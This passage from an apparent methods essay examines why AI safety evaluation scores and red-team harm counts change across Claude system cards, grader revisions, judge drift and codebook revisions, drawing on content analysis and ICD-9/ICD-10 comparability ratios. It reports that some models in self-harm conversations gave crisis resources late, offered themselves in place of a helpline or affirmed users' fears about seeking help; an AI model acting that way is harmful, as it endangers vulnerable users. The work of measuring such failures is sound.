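The series continues with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, dated 17 February, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June. The table shows the overall harmless response rate for three models on the main single-turn test.

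| Model | Early February | 17 February | 7 April | 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 99.64% | 99.63% | 99.27% | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | 99.38% | 98.53% | 97.71% |
| Mythos Preview | – | – | 97.84% | 95.86% |

The failure rate for Opus 4.6 doubled from 0.36% to 0.73%. For Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 0.62% to 1.47% and then to 2.29%, almost four times the first figure. These differences look small in the reported rates because those rates are close to 100%.

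Several comparisons suggest that the test changed rather than the models. Four models appear in both February cards, which came out within weeks of each other, and none of their scores differed by more than 0.08 points. The harder test kept its categories between February and April, although Anthropic cut it from 5,000 prompts per category to 1,000. Opus 4.6 scored 99.18% on it in February and 99.19% in April. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 99.40% to 99.27%, a much smaller drop than on the main test. The rate at which Sonnet 4.6 refused innocent questions also stayed almost the same, at 0.41%, 0.41% and 0.40%.

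A rough calculation shows that the new categories could account for nearly all of the doubling for Opus 4.6. The June card counts 16 policy areas. Suppose that the April test had 16 as well, with equal numbers of prompts, and that Opus 4.6 still failed 0.36% of the time in 14 of them. It failed 1.45% of the disordered-eating prompts and, according to Anthropic, less than 5% of those on illegal substances. The overall failure rate would then be at most

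(14 × 0.36% + 1.45% + 5%) / 16 = 0.72%,

which is very close to the reported 0.73%. The cards don't give the real weights, so this shows only that the explanation is plausible.

The further drop for Sonnet 4.6 in June is harder to explain. Anthropic attributes such differences to "routine evaluation updates" but does not list the updates to the single-turn prompts. The June card also reports a second score for Sonnet 4.6, 98.29%, measured with the standing instructions used on claude.ai. That is still below the April figure, so switching between the two set-ups would not explain the drop.

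About a quarter of Mythos Preview's apparent 2-point drop comes from a change in reporting. Many Claude models can run with or without "thinking", a mode in which they reason at greater length before replying. In April, the overall figure for Mythos Preview averaged the two modes, 98.33% without thinking and 97.35% with it. In June, Anthropic reported Mythos and Fable models with thinking only, but kept the average for Opus and Sonnet models. Comparing only the results with thinking, Mythos Preview fell from 97.35% to 95.86%.

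### Tracing a deficit to one category

In April, Mythos Preview scored 1.4 points below Opus 4.6. Anthropic traced the gap almost entirely to the new substances category, where more than 25% of Mythos Preview's responses were inappropriate.

The size of the gap fits this explanation. If substances made up one-sixteenth of the prompts, the two models' failure rates in that category would have to differ by about 23 points (1.43 × 16) to produce the whole gap. Rates above 25% and below 5% differ by more than 20 points.

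Anthropic also pointed to the harder test, which had no prompts on illegal substances. Mythos Preview scored 99.14% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 99.19%, a difference well within the margin of error. This supports Anthropic's explanation, but the failure rates within the substances category are more direct evidence, because the harder test differed from the main test in other ways too. It was in English only, and the gap on the main test's English prompts was 0.73 points, about half the overall gap. It also used machine-written prompts with less explicit wording.

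Mythos Preview did handle questions about drugs worse than Opus 4.6, but with February's categories this weakness would probably not have shown up in the headline figure. Anthropic added the new category partly to drive improvement in later models. Comparing Mythos Preview's 97.84% with the 99.64% that Opus 4.6 got in February overstates the difference between the models, because 0.37 of those 1.8 percentage points come from the drop in Opus 4.6's own score.

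### A self-harm score that fell by 24 points

The multi-turn scores for suicide and self-harm changed much more than the single-turn scores, starting with a change to the grader. In February, Sonnet 4.6 behaved appropriately in 98% (±4) of these conversations. Anthropic's experts then read the transcripts and found problems that the grader's criteria didn't cover. The model sometimes gave crisis resources late or not at all, offered itself as an alternative to a helpline, or affirmed users' fears about seeking help.

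Anthropic then replaced the grader with two, one for suicide and one for self-harm, partly to catch these problems. In codebook terms, this was a redefinition based on reading the material. In April, Sonnet 4.6 scored 76% (±12), and Opus 4.6 scored 64% (±14), down from 82% (±11).

Mythos Preview scored 94% (±7) on the April version, and Anthropic reported a statistically significant improvement over Opus 4.6. In June it scored 70% (±13). It was 18 points ahead of Sonnet 4.6 in April and 4 points behind in June, although the June difference is within the margins of error. The table compares the two models on several tests.

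| Test | Mythos Preview, April | Mythos Preview, June | Sonnet 4.6, April | Sonnet 4.6, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, single-turn | 99.58% | 99.60% | 99.48% | 99.65% |
| Disordered eating, single-turn | 98.20% | 95.90% | 98.07% | 97.21% |
| Self-harm, multi-turn | 94% | 70% | 76% | 74% |
| Child safety, multi-turn | 98% | 85% | 96% | 92% |

There are at least five possible causes for the 24-point drop, and more than one may have contributed.

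**Thinking mode.** The June figure for Mythos Preview is for thinking only, and the April card doesn't state which mode the multi-turn tests used. The margins of error offer a clue. If they are ordinary 95% margins, the number of conversations behind a score p with margin m is about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m².

This gives about 45 to 50 conversations for each model in April. For June it gives about 48 for Mythos Preview but about 91 for Sonnet 4.6, as would happen if Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.6 both with and without thinking and Mythos Preview in only one of those modes. The April tests may therefore have used a single mode. If that mode was without thinking, the two Mythos Preview scores come from different settings. Mythos Preview's single-turn results in April were also worse with thinking than without.

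Anthropic may have revised the graders again after April. If the grading had become stricter overall, Sonnet 4.6's score should also have dropped, but it fell by only 2 points. A new rule could still affect one model much more than another if it covers something that only one of them tends to do.

Claude Opus 4.1 simulated the user in the transcripts that Anthropic published in February. By the end of June, Claude Opus 4.6 had that role. The cards for Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 don't give the date of the switch. A more capable simulated user might apply pressure more skilfully, and some models might resist it better than others.

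**The test cases.** Anthropic adds and refines these over time. New cases could have been harder for Mythos Preview in particular.

Combining the two margins gives about ±15 points for the difference, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a 24-point drop. The true margin is probably wider, because each test case produces several similar conversations.

The drop in child safety scores suggests that something affected Mythos Preview across multi-turn tests, possibly the change in thinking mode. The cards do not include enough information to determine the cause. April scores for each thinking mode would help, as would regrading the April transcripts with the June graders.

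### Testing older models again

Anthropic's main remedy for changes like these is to run older models on the current test and report their results beside the new model's. This works well for comparisons within one card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 9 June covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, and reports some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. In the card of 30 June, Mythos 5 scored 54% (±14) on the multi-turn version.

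The newer model scored 16 points lower than Mythos Preview in the same June table, a difference that could be chance because the combined margin of error is about 19 points. Compared with Mythos Preview's April score, the drop would have been 40 points, so retesting the older model removed more than half of the apparent regression.

A developer can rerun older models on a revised test only if it still has access to them. For the June card, Anthropic substantially revised its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance. By then it had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from use in response to a US export control directive, so it could not run them on the revised tests and marked their results "n/a". Their other multi-turn results stayed in the chart. Fable 5 was also missing from the chart on political even-handedness, because Anthropic had changed how it graded some replies and had not rerun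 the model.

Saved transcripts would have helped with only one of these gaps. A developer can apply a new grader to old replies, so Anthropic could have updated the even-handedness scores without access to Fable 5. Old replies don't show how a withdrawn model would respond to new scenarios, but a developer can run the new model on the old scenarios. Sonnet 5 was available in June, so Anthropic could have run it on the previous tracking and surveillance tests and compared the results with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, if it had earlier scores for them.

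By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again compared a new model with Mythos 5 on tracking and surveillance. The gap in June was therefore temporary, but a similar gap could not be filled if the older model had been permanently retired.

Each card also includes only some older models. Opus 4.6 is missing from the June table of harmless response rates, and none of the models in the February tables appear in the September one. To compare the first and last cards in the series, a reader has to go through models that appear in neighbouring cards, and each intermediate comparison adds uncertainty.

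Scores for the same model can also come from different set-ups. On claude.ai, Fable 5 had a harmless response rate of 98.51% in the June card and 99.54% in the September card. Without the website's instructions, it scored 96.94% in both cards. Sonnet 5's score on claude.ai also stayed the same, at 99.20%. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic changed the instructions Fable 5 receives on the website. The score may therefore have improved because the product did, even though the underlying model was the same.

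### Wider scenarios and stricter grading in September

The September card reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% (±0.73) for Fable 5.1 without the website's instructions. Comparing this with the 99.64% for Opus 4.6 in February would be misleading, since the failure rate for the same model, Sonnet 4.6, nearly quadrupled between February and June. The comparison would suggest a fifteenfold rise in failures, from 0.36% to 5.33%.

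In the September table, Fable 5.1 still scored almost 2 points below Opus 5, which Anthropic had released shortly before. Anthropic attributes most of that gap to illegal substances, the category it added in April. Grading in that category is deliberately strict. Many of the failing replies discouraged drug use but included practical details, such as how to make an injection safer. A reader who considers such advice useful harm reduction would count fewer failures in the same replies.

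Anthropic also replaced its multi-turn tests on influence operations, which are organized attempts to manipulate public opinion. The old tests covered fake accounts, networks of bots and campaigns disguised as grassroots movements. The new tests cover these and less obvious forms of help, such as debugging code, classifying posts or editing text for a covert campaign. A score is based on 160 conversations, 10 for each of 16 scenarios.

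The grading changed at the same time. Partial help towards a harmful outcome now counts as harmful, even if the model stops before completing the request. In one conversation described in the card, the model helped with the legitimate messaging for a social media campaign, but refused to write the coordinated posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. Anthropic's reviewers gave this as an example of the model declining the most harmful steps. Under the new rule, a grader could still count the conversation as harmful if it treated the messaging as partial help.

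Anthropic reports older models' scores on the new tests, so readers can compare those models with Mythos 5.1 under the same rules. But if an older model's score is lower than in a previous card, readers can't tell whether the new scenarios were harder or the grading was stricter. Anthropic could separate the two effects by also grading the new conversations under the old rule. The difference between the two scores would show the effect of the stricter grading, and the rest of the change would come mainly from the new scenarios.

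## Whether to fix the codebook, keep revising it, or not count at all

Anthropic could change its test categories and still compare models, because it could send the new prompts to the old models. A team that counts attempts by human testers can't do this, because the same people would not make the same attempts twice, so it has to decide how much the codebook may change during counting. Qualitative researchers have argued about this for decades, mostly over interviews and documents rather than attacks on AI systems. Some fix the codebook before they count, others keep revising it, and others see little use in the counts.

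### Three positions on counting

Content analysis sorts texts into categories that an analyst can count, and its practitioners test a codebook before they rely on the numbers. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff has an investigator write the coding instructions first, without reference to the particular texts to be coded. Several coders then code the same sample separately, without discussing the task and using only the written instructions. The investigator ignores any new code a coder invents, except as a suggestion for improving the instructions before a later coding effort.

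When coders agree under these conditions, other people could probably repeat their work, a property Krippendorff calls replicability. He considers it stronger evidence than stability, which shows only that one coder makes the same decisions twice. Accuracy would be better still, but measuring it requires a trusted set of correct labels, which rarely exists. Coders who know each other well, discuss hard cases or settle doubts by consensus will agree more often, but their agreement no longer shows that strangers would code the same way. Several of the red-teaming studies described earlier settled their codes by discussion, which is a good way to write a codebook but doesn't properly test whether other people can apply it consistently.

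Replicable coding also lets a reader use the coding instructions to work back from a count to the kind of attempts counted. For example, a reader who sees a count of 60 under "fraud" can use the definition to tell what kind of attempts those were, but not if the definition changed after the 30th attempt.

Grounded theorists keep revising their categories because they want them to fit the data, and they don't know which ones will fit until they have read much of it. Glaser thought that an analyst building a theory can't code everything first and analyze it afterwards, because the analyst is constantly redesigning the concepts.

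The two schools disagree less than they seem to. Someone has to develop a codebook before Krippendorff's coders can apply it, and Glaser expected the rigorous counting to come later. The two approaches conflict when a team wants to use the same attempts both to discover new harms and to report how common they are.

Braun and Clarke, in *One size fits all?*, object to journal editors and reviewers who demand measures of coder agreement from every thematic analysis. In their own version, reflexive thematic analysis, the codes evolve throughout and openly depend on the researcher's interpretation. They argue in the University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis* that if no single coding is correct, agreement between two researchers shows only that they learned to code in the same way. They add that codebooks tend to produce superficial codes, because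 several people have to apply them consistently.

The pair generally advise against reporting how many participants expressed a theme, but allow that numbers are occasionally useful. How often people mention something does not determine how much it matters. Silence is also hard to interpret. If 12 of 20 men in an interview study express a view, the other eight may disagree with it, or the subject may never have come up. A survey avoids this problem by asking everyone the same question with the same possible answers.

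This last argument applies much more to counts from open-ended red teaming than to counts from a fixed set of prompts. Open-ended red teaming resembles the interviews, so if none of 200 attempts asked about drugs, the zero doesn't show that the model would refuse such requests. A fixed set of prompts resembles the survey, because every model gets the same requests. Harm categories also differ from themes in Braun and Clarke's sense, which are patterns of shared meaning. A fraud category is closer to what they call a "domain summary", which covers everything people said on a topic, and it makes more sense to count attempts on a topic than to count interpretations.

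Their point about importance holds for any kind of red teaming, but a count can still show whether something became more or less common.

Their doubt about agreement matters even more when language models do the coding, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that model judges can agree with one another while drifting from human judgement. But coders who share training give a team much of what it needs to compare two rounds. If the coders in both rounds put phishing emails under fraud, the fraud counts may still show a real rise, but they will mislead if the second round simply has more phishing.

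Codebooks are hard to avoid with large collections. Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace set out in *DeTAILS* to support reflexive analysis of Reddit posts with a language model. Because there was so much data, they used an editable codebook, which their program builds from a subset of the posts and applies to the rest. After 18 qualitative researchers tried the program, the team concluded that it supported codebook analysis instead. Participants tended to check the model's output rather than question their own assumptions. A red team with tens of thousands of transcripts would face the same pressure to use a codebook.

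### Criteria that change during grading

Fixing a codebook in advance assumes that its writers know what they mean before they see the data. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) tested a grading tool called EvalGen with nine people who used language models in their work. The supplied task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria for a good answer, most of them from a list GPT-4 suggested, and graded answers as good or bad. The tool then selected automatic checks that matched their grades.

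Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns. They first failed any answer with an exception, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. The line "the entities are proper nouns" in a codebook would have read the same before and after this change. Shankar and colleagues call such changes criteria drift.

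People also read the same rule differently. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags in the answers. One thought it meant the model should ignore "#Nike", while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second participant.

Another participant twice gave an answer a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing the answer was bad. Those grades would raise the grader's score on Krippendorff's measure of stability, although they no longer expressed the grader's opinion.

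Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs. Their study can't establish that in general, because it had nine participants, who worked mostly on one task and graded lists of names rather than harm. It also gives no estimate of how much a harm count would change. But it does show that a criterion's meaning can change while its wording stays the same, even when the criterion is as plain as "proper nouns".

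Later researchers have built tools around the finding. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a program for people who want a language model to score texts. Users compare texts that have the same score and texts that have different scores to work out what separates them, and their rules have to cover every text, including awkward cases. *RubricCraft* (2026) keeps the judging model fixed and looks for faults in the written criteria given to that model.

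A language model won't necessarily follow a clearly written codebook, as the tests with swapped category names showed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and reversed the meaning of the grading criteria without changing the conversations or answers. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed its verdict every time. Gemma did so in 16.8% of cases and Llama in 32.2%. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty, but probably not enough to explain failure rates of 83% and 68%.

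Rewording the prompt can also change a model's labels, even when the definition stays the same. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes measuring inter-prompt reliability, the consistency of a model's labels across prompts with equivalent meanings. It recommends using the majority rating to reduce the noise.

### Coders that change under a fixed codebook

Perspective is a free tool from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores texts for toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make someone leave a discussion. That definition stayed much the same for years, but Jigsaw retrained the underlying model from time to time, often without telling users.

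Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how changes in Perspective's scoring affected published results. They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to provoke toxic text. Perspective had scored 21,744 of them as toxic by September 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023. Pozzobon and colleagues describe this as a 49% reduction, although the two counts give 46%.

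They then turned to HELM, a benchmark that ranked 37 language models. HELM had saved the text each model wrote in response to the same prompts, so the team could rescore all of it with the April 2023 version of Perspective. The table shows some results for the main measure, the fraction of texts that Perspective classed as toxic. The least toxic model ranks first.

| Model | Published score | Score in April 2023 | Published rank | New rank |
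|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 32 | 27 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 31 | 34 |
| Anthropic stanford-online-all-v4-s3 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 26 | 31 |

On a second measure, based on the most toxic text a model wrote for each prompt, text-curie-001 rose from 34th to 23rd, although none of the models had written anything new. HELM had existed for less than six months, but its published ranking already mixed scores from different versions of Perspective because it had scored each model when that model joined the benchmark. Only 13 models received a different score on the main measure, but 24 changed rank, because a model could lose its place when another's score fell.

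A red team that upgrades Llama Guard between rounds and keeps the old labels makes the same mistake. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that a benchmark's operators rescore a control set whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the operators should rescore every earlier model.

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the tool, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They also found that the tool's public definition of toxicity had differed from its annotation instructions from the start. The public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but annotators could apply the label for either reason, so the model learned a broader category than the public definition describes.

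According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to rescore old texts or score new ones with it. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The saved scores can serve as a fixed reference for historical comparisons, but they can't show how Perspective would have scored a new model's replies.

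General-purpose language models can change in the same way. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, warn that model names ending in "latest" switch to newer versions without notice. They describe an earlier study in which Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated the same labeling tasks over several months. The labels varied enough to affect statistical results based on them. Results from most of the language models varied more between runs than those from human coders, but results from a Llama model run on the researchers' own computer varied less.

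Timoneda and Vallejo Vera think this comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because it set several models against a single pool of crowdworkers. Labels from three new research assistants every month might also have varied a great deal. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend models with downloadable weights, since a team can save the exact version and use it again. In their tests, one such model, Gemma 4, scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 in three runs on political advertisements, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the correct labels the model identified with how many of its labels were correct. Gemma was therefore very consistent but fairly inaccurate. Braun and Clarke would similarly warn that two people with the same training can agree and both be wrong.

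Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also note that a steady overall score can hide changes in individual labels. A coder could miss ten scams in one round and ten threats in the next, and get the same score both times.

If a team can't keep its coder unchanged, it can check the coder for changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a method for companies that use a language model to judge a product continuously. When the scores change, the cause may be the product or the judge. To tell which, the current judge regularly rescores a fixed set of human-labeled items, called anchors. Changes in the product can't affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge has changed.

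A team that checks the gap often enough will eventually see a large difference by chance. Li's method treats the evidence like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the gap has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20, however long the betting goes on. By contrast, rerunning an ordinary significance test after each new item raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

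Li tested the method on two real changes to a judge. The first replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which shifted scores by only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method correctly attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs. The second change made the judge's prompt stricter, which made the product appear to get worse. The method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all 240 runs on a second, where the stricter prompt had lowered scores further.

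The datasets contained ordinary assistant replies and summaries, not red-team transcripts, but a red team could use anchors in the same way. It could keep a few hundred attempts with human labels and have its coder relabel them in every round. The anchors would need to include examples of each harm category, because a coder can change how it labels hate without changing how it labels fraud. They would not reveal criteria drift among the people who wrote the labels, since those labels stay fixed.

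### New harms under an old codebook

Freezing both the codebook and the coder removes these sources of change, but the attempts keep changing. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, because people invent new slurs and coded language. A frozen coder will gradually miss more of this new language.

New kinds of harm are another difficulty. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* started from ten harm categories by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, and added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A count using only the original ten categories would not have shown any of these separately.

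The tracker's language model rates every incident in every category, from negligible to catastrophic. A new category therefore doesn't need to take incidents away from the old ones, whereas it does when each attempt gets only one label. But the scheme leaves no unclassified cases to inspect, so an incident with an unforeseen harm could be rated "negligible" in all 13 categories and look harmless.

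With one label per attempt, coders can put a new harm under "other". The share of "other" will then grow, which can warn the team that the codebook is out of date. Suppose that "other" holds 40 of 500 attempts in one round (8%) and 85 of 500 in the next (17%). The standard error of the difference between two shares p and q, each from n attempts, is

√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n).

Here it is about 2 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 9 points. A rise from 8% to 9% would mean very little. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. A tester who repeats one template 40 times could also produce a sudden rise, so someone still has to read the attempts.

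The warning fails if coders force the new harm into existing codes rather than "other". Suppose the second round contains 30 attempts involving a new harm, but coders put only 6 under "other" and spread the other 24 over the existing codes. "Other" rises from 40 to 46, which looks like chance. Telling coders to use "other" only as a last resort makes this more likely. So does using a classifier with no such category, like the moderation tool that missed most of the fake news in the experiment by Wan and colleagues.

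A team can look for cases forced into categories that don't fit by reading a random sample from each named category as well as from "other". It can also ask coders to mark doubtful labels. The standard prompt that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose has the model report high, medium or low confidence with each label. If low-confidence labels become more common under "fraud", the category may include a new kind of case, although a language model's confidence is only a rough guide.

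"Other" can also grow because the team narrowed a neighbouring code, as with the personal insults in the earlier example. Its size is therefore most useful as a warning when the rest of the codebook stays fixed.

### Ways to revise and still count

A team can revise the codebook on one portion of the attempts and count harms on another. Every counted attempt then gets a label from the same version, and the team avoids overestimating harms whose codes it has just added. For example, suppose a harm occurs in 2% of attempts, and a team adds a code only after finding at least three examples in a batch of 50. The chance of finding that many is about 8%. When it happens, the harm makes up at least 6% of the batch, three times its real rate, so counting that batch would exaggerate the harm, while counting a fresh portion would give a fair estimate.

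The team should choose the portion at random, since a codebook based on the first month's attempts may not suit the last month's. It should also keep all attempts from one campaign together, because otherwise near-copies of the same attempt will appear both in the portion and among the attempts to be counted. A random portion can still miss rare harms. If one attempt in 500 involves a certain harm, a portion of 200 has only about a one-in-three chance of containing an example. The harm will probably first turn up during the count, when the team has to put it under "other" and save the new code for later.

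Splitting the data this way helps within a single round, but if the team develops another codebook for the next round, the two sets of counts will still be based on different definitions.

Another compromise keeps a few broad categories stable and lets the codes beneath them change. The team reports the broad totals over time and uses the narrower codes to study each round. Splits and mergers inside a broad category don't affect its total, but other revisions can. In the earlier example, 47 of 200 attempts changed codes when the team revised its codebook. If the broad categories were harm to oneself, crime, hate and other, only 12 of those 47 would have stayed in the same broad category. The total for crime would have risen from 60 to 80, because the 20 drug attempts would have moved there from "other".

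The team could have prevented most of this by giving each broad category its own leftover code. The first coders could then have put the drug attempts under "other crime" and the five on disordered eating under "other harm to oneself". Only the 10 personal insults would have moved from one broad category to another. This works only if the definitions are broad enough to cover harms nobody has named yet and coders apply them that way.

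Broad totals also hide changes that offset each other. The crime total stays at 80 if fraud falls by 20 and requests for drugs rise by 20. Stable top categories are therefore better for following a general trend than for deciding which safeguard to improve.

A team can also revise only on announced dates, such as every January. Coders record their suggestions in the meantime, much as Krippendorff recommends, and readers know where to expect a break in the figures. The main drawback is that a harm that appears in February has no count of its own until the following January. A serious case shouldn't wait that long, so the team can report it at once as a single finding, without estimating how common it is, and add the code on the next revision date.

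Announced revision dates only work if the coder, too, changes only on those dates. A team that uses the "latest" version of a model as its coder may publish a codebook every January and have the model change in June without notice. Saving the model avoids this. If the team can't save it, regular checks on the anchors should at least show roughly when the model changed, so that the team can recode the attempts that came after the change.

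## Converting counts from one codebook version to another

A red team that kept the transcripts of a past round can recode them under a new codebook version. For example, the earlier team with 200 attempts narrowed "hate" to attacks on a group in version 2. Its first round had 50 attempts under hate in version 1, but has only 40 when recoded under version 2. The team runs another round of 200 attempts, codes them under version 2 and finds 44 under hate. The count therefore rose by 10% under the same definition, although comparing the original counts would show a 12% fall.

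The rise of 4 is for these 400 attempts only. Conversion removes only the effect of the codebook change, so chance variation between rounds remains. If the team treats each round as a sample of what its testers might have tried, the difference between the two counts has a standard error of about 8, so the rise could easily be chance.

The team could have reached the figure of 40, or something near it, in three ways that take different amounts of work. Regrouping combines categories until both versions cover the same attempts, and needs little or no rereading. Bridge coding means coding a sample under both versions to measure the effect of the change. Recoding everything takes the most work but requires the least estimation.

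### Regrouping to shared categories

An analyst regroups codes using a mapping table that shows how old codes correspond to new ones. Starting from one old code, the analyst adds every new code that received any of its attempts, then every other old code that had attempts moved to those new codes, and repeats both steps until there is nothing left to add. The old codes in the group then have the same total as the new ones.

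In the example, fraud absorbed only scams and impersonation, so that group has 60 attempts under both versions and regrouping allows an exact comparison. Hate is linked through "other" to drugs, disordered eating and self-harm, so everything except fraud falls into a single group of 140, and hate cannot be compared separately.

Health statisticians regroup old codes into the new categories before they try more expensive methods. They classify deaths with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and the United States switched from its ninth revision to its tenth in 1999. The list of causes in the published tables also grew from 72 to 113. The old list combined accidents with the adverse effects of medical care, while the new one separates them, so a reader matching the two by name would see a fall in accidents that came only from the change in categories. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues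 (2001) avoided this in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* by first sorting the ICD-9 codes into the 113 new causes.

Adding two old codes together can nearly remove the break that a revision causes in a series, but it loses the distinction between them. Under ICD-9, coders used the Alzheimer's code only for a definite diagnosis, and put wordings such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia. Under ICD-10, any mention of Alzheimer's is enough for the Alzheimer's code. In 1996 the two old codes together had 33,274 deaths, 1.56 times as many as Alzheimer's alone. When Anderson and colleagues coded the same deaths under both revisions, the Alzheimer's count was 1.55 times as high under ICD-10 as under ICD-9.

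Regrouping codes to fit one revision can make them fit another less well. *Comparability ratio*, a reference page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes how the agency recalculated some death rates for 1980–1998 using ICD-9 codes closer to the ICD-10 categories. Nobody measured how this affected the earlier break between ICD-8 and ICD-9.

### The same deaths under ICD-9 and ICD-10

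Where regrouping isn't enough, statisticians measure the break directly. Anderson and colleagues took deaths from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded them again under ICD-10, mostly with software. Their file covered 1,852,671 of that year's 2,314,690 deaths, or 80%. For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9.

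| Cause of death | ICD-9 | ICD-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septicemia (a severe bloodstream infection) | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.1949 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 |
| Renal failure | 18,758 | 24,290 | 1.2949 |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.6982 |
| Suicide | 18,422 | 18,352 | 0.9962 |
| Kidney cancer | 9,521 | 9,521 | 1.0000 |

The count of pneumonia deaths fell mainly because ICD-10 changed the rule for choosing between causes. Each death gets one underlying cause, and ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than ICD-9 did. If a death certificate lists both a stroke and pneumonia, coders are more likely to choose the stroke under ICD-10 than under ICD-9. A red team that allows one label per attempt would see a similar shift in its counts if it changed which harm takes priority.

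An analyst converts an old count by multiplying it by the ratio. The United States recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998 and 63,686 in 1999, an apparent fall of 30.7%. The converted figure for 1998 is 91,871 × 0.6982 = 64,144, which reduces the fall to 0.7%.

Cases can move between categories even when the ratio is 1. In a later and fuller version of the 1996 data, 348 deaths left the kidney cancer category and 308 others entered it. The total hardly changed, but anyone studying individual cases would have a partly different set.

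The 80% was a nonrandom sample with few difficult cases, because the software rejected more than 450,000 records and staff had coded only 13,703 of those by hand when the study came out. Difficult cases may move between categories differently from easy ones. Anderson and colleagues withheld ratios for causes with less than half their deaths in the file, and generally for those with fewer than 20 deaths under either revision. A red team that bridge-codes only short, clear transcripts would introduce the same bias.

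Most of the final ratios on the CDC page are close to the preliminary ones, such as 1.58 for Alzheimer's and 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia. The ratio for motor vehicle accidents changed much more, from 0.85 to 0.95. Under ICD-10 as written, coders could count a crash in this category only if the certificate made clear that a motor vehicle was involved. US officials then decided to include any vehicle accident on a highway or road. A ratio therefore depends on the coding instructions as well as the list of codes, so a team that changes its instructions after bridge coding has to measure the ratio again.

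Countries also measure their own ratios. Statistics Canada's *Comparability of ICD-10 and ICD-9 for Mortality Statistics in Canada* (2005) reports a similar study of Canadian deaths from 1999.

### Twenty-five recoded attempts

With nearly two million deaths, sampling error hardly affects the ratio for a common cause. A red team's sample is far smaller. Suppose the team recodes only 25 of the 50 old hate attempts, chosen at random, and 20 of them keep the code. The estimated share is 0.8, and the converted count is 50 × 0.8 = 40. If O is the old count, n the number recoded and s the share that keeps the code, the 95% margin of error is roughly

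1.96 × O × √(s(1 − s)/n × (1 − n/O)).

This gives about 6. The last factor, 1 − n/O, accounts for the team having already read half of the attempts. Without it the margin is about 8, which suits a team that wants to apply the share to other attempts of the same kind. The first round's count under version 2 is between about 34 and 46 with the smaller margin, or about 32 and 48 with the larger. Both ranges include the second round's 44, so the sample doesn't establish that hate rose.

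The old count also adds uncertainty if the team wants to generalize beyond the attempts it has. For example, Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* converts the state's 317 septicemia deaths in 1998 to 379. There were 376 in 1999, so an apparent rise of 19% disappears. The department puts a margin of about 4 around the 379, but this covers only the error in the ratio. The method that Anderson and colleagues describe also allows for chance variation in the number of deaths, whose relative standard error is 1/√317, or 5.6%. That widens the margin to about 42. The conclusion about septicemia is the same with either margin, but with the narrow one an analyst could mistake a difference of 10 deaths for a real change. Wisconsin does not convert counts below 100, which would rule out every category in the red-team example.

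### Attempts that enter from other codes

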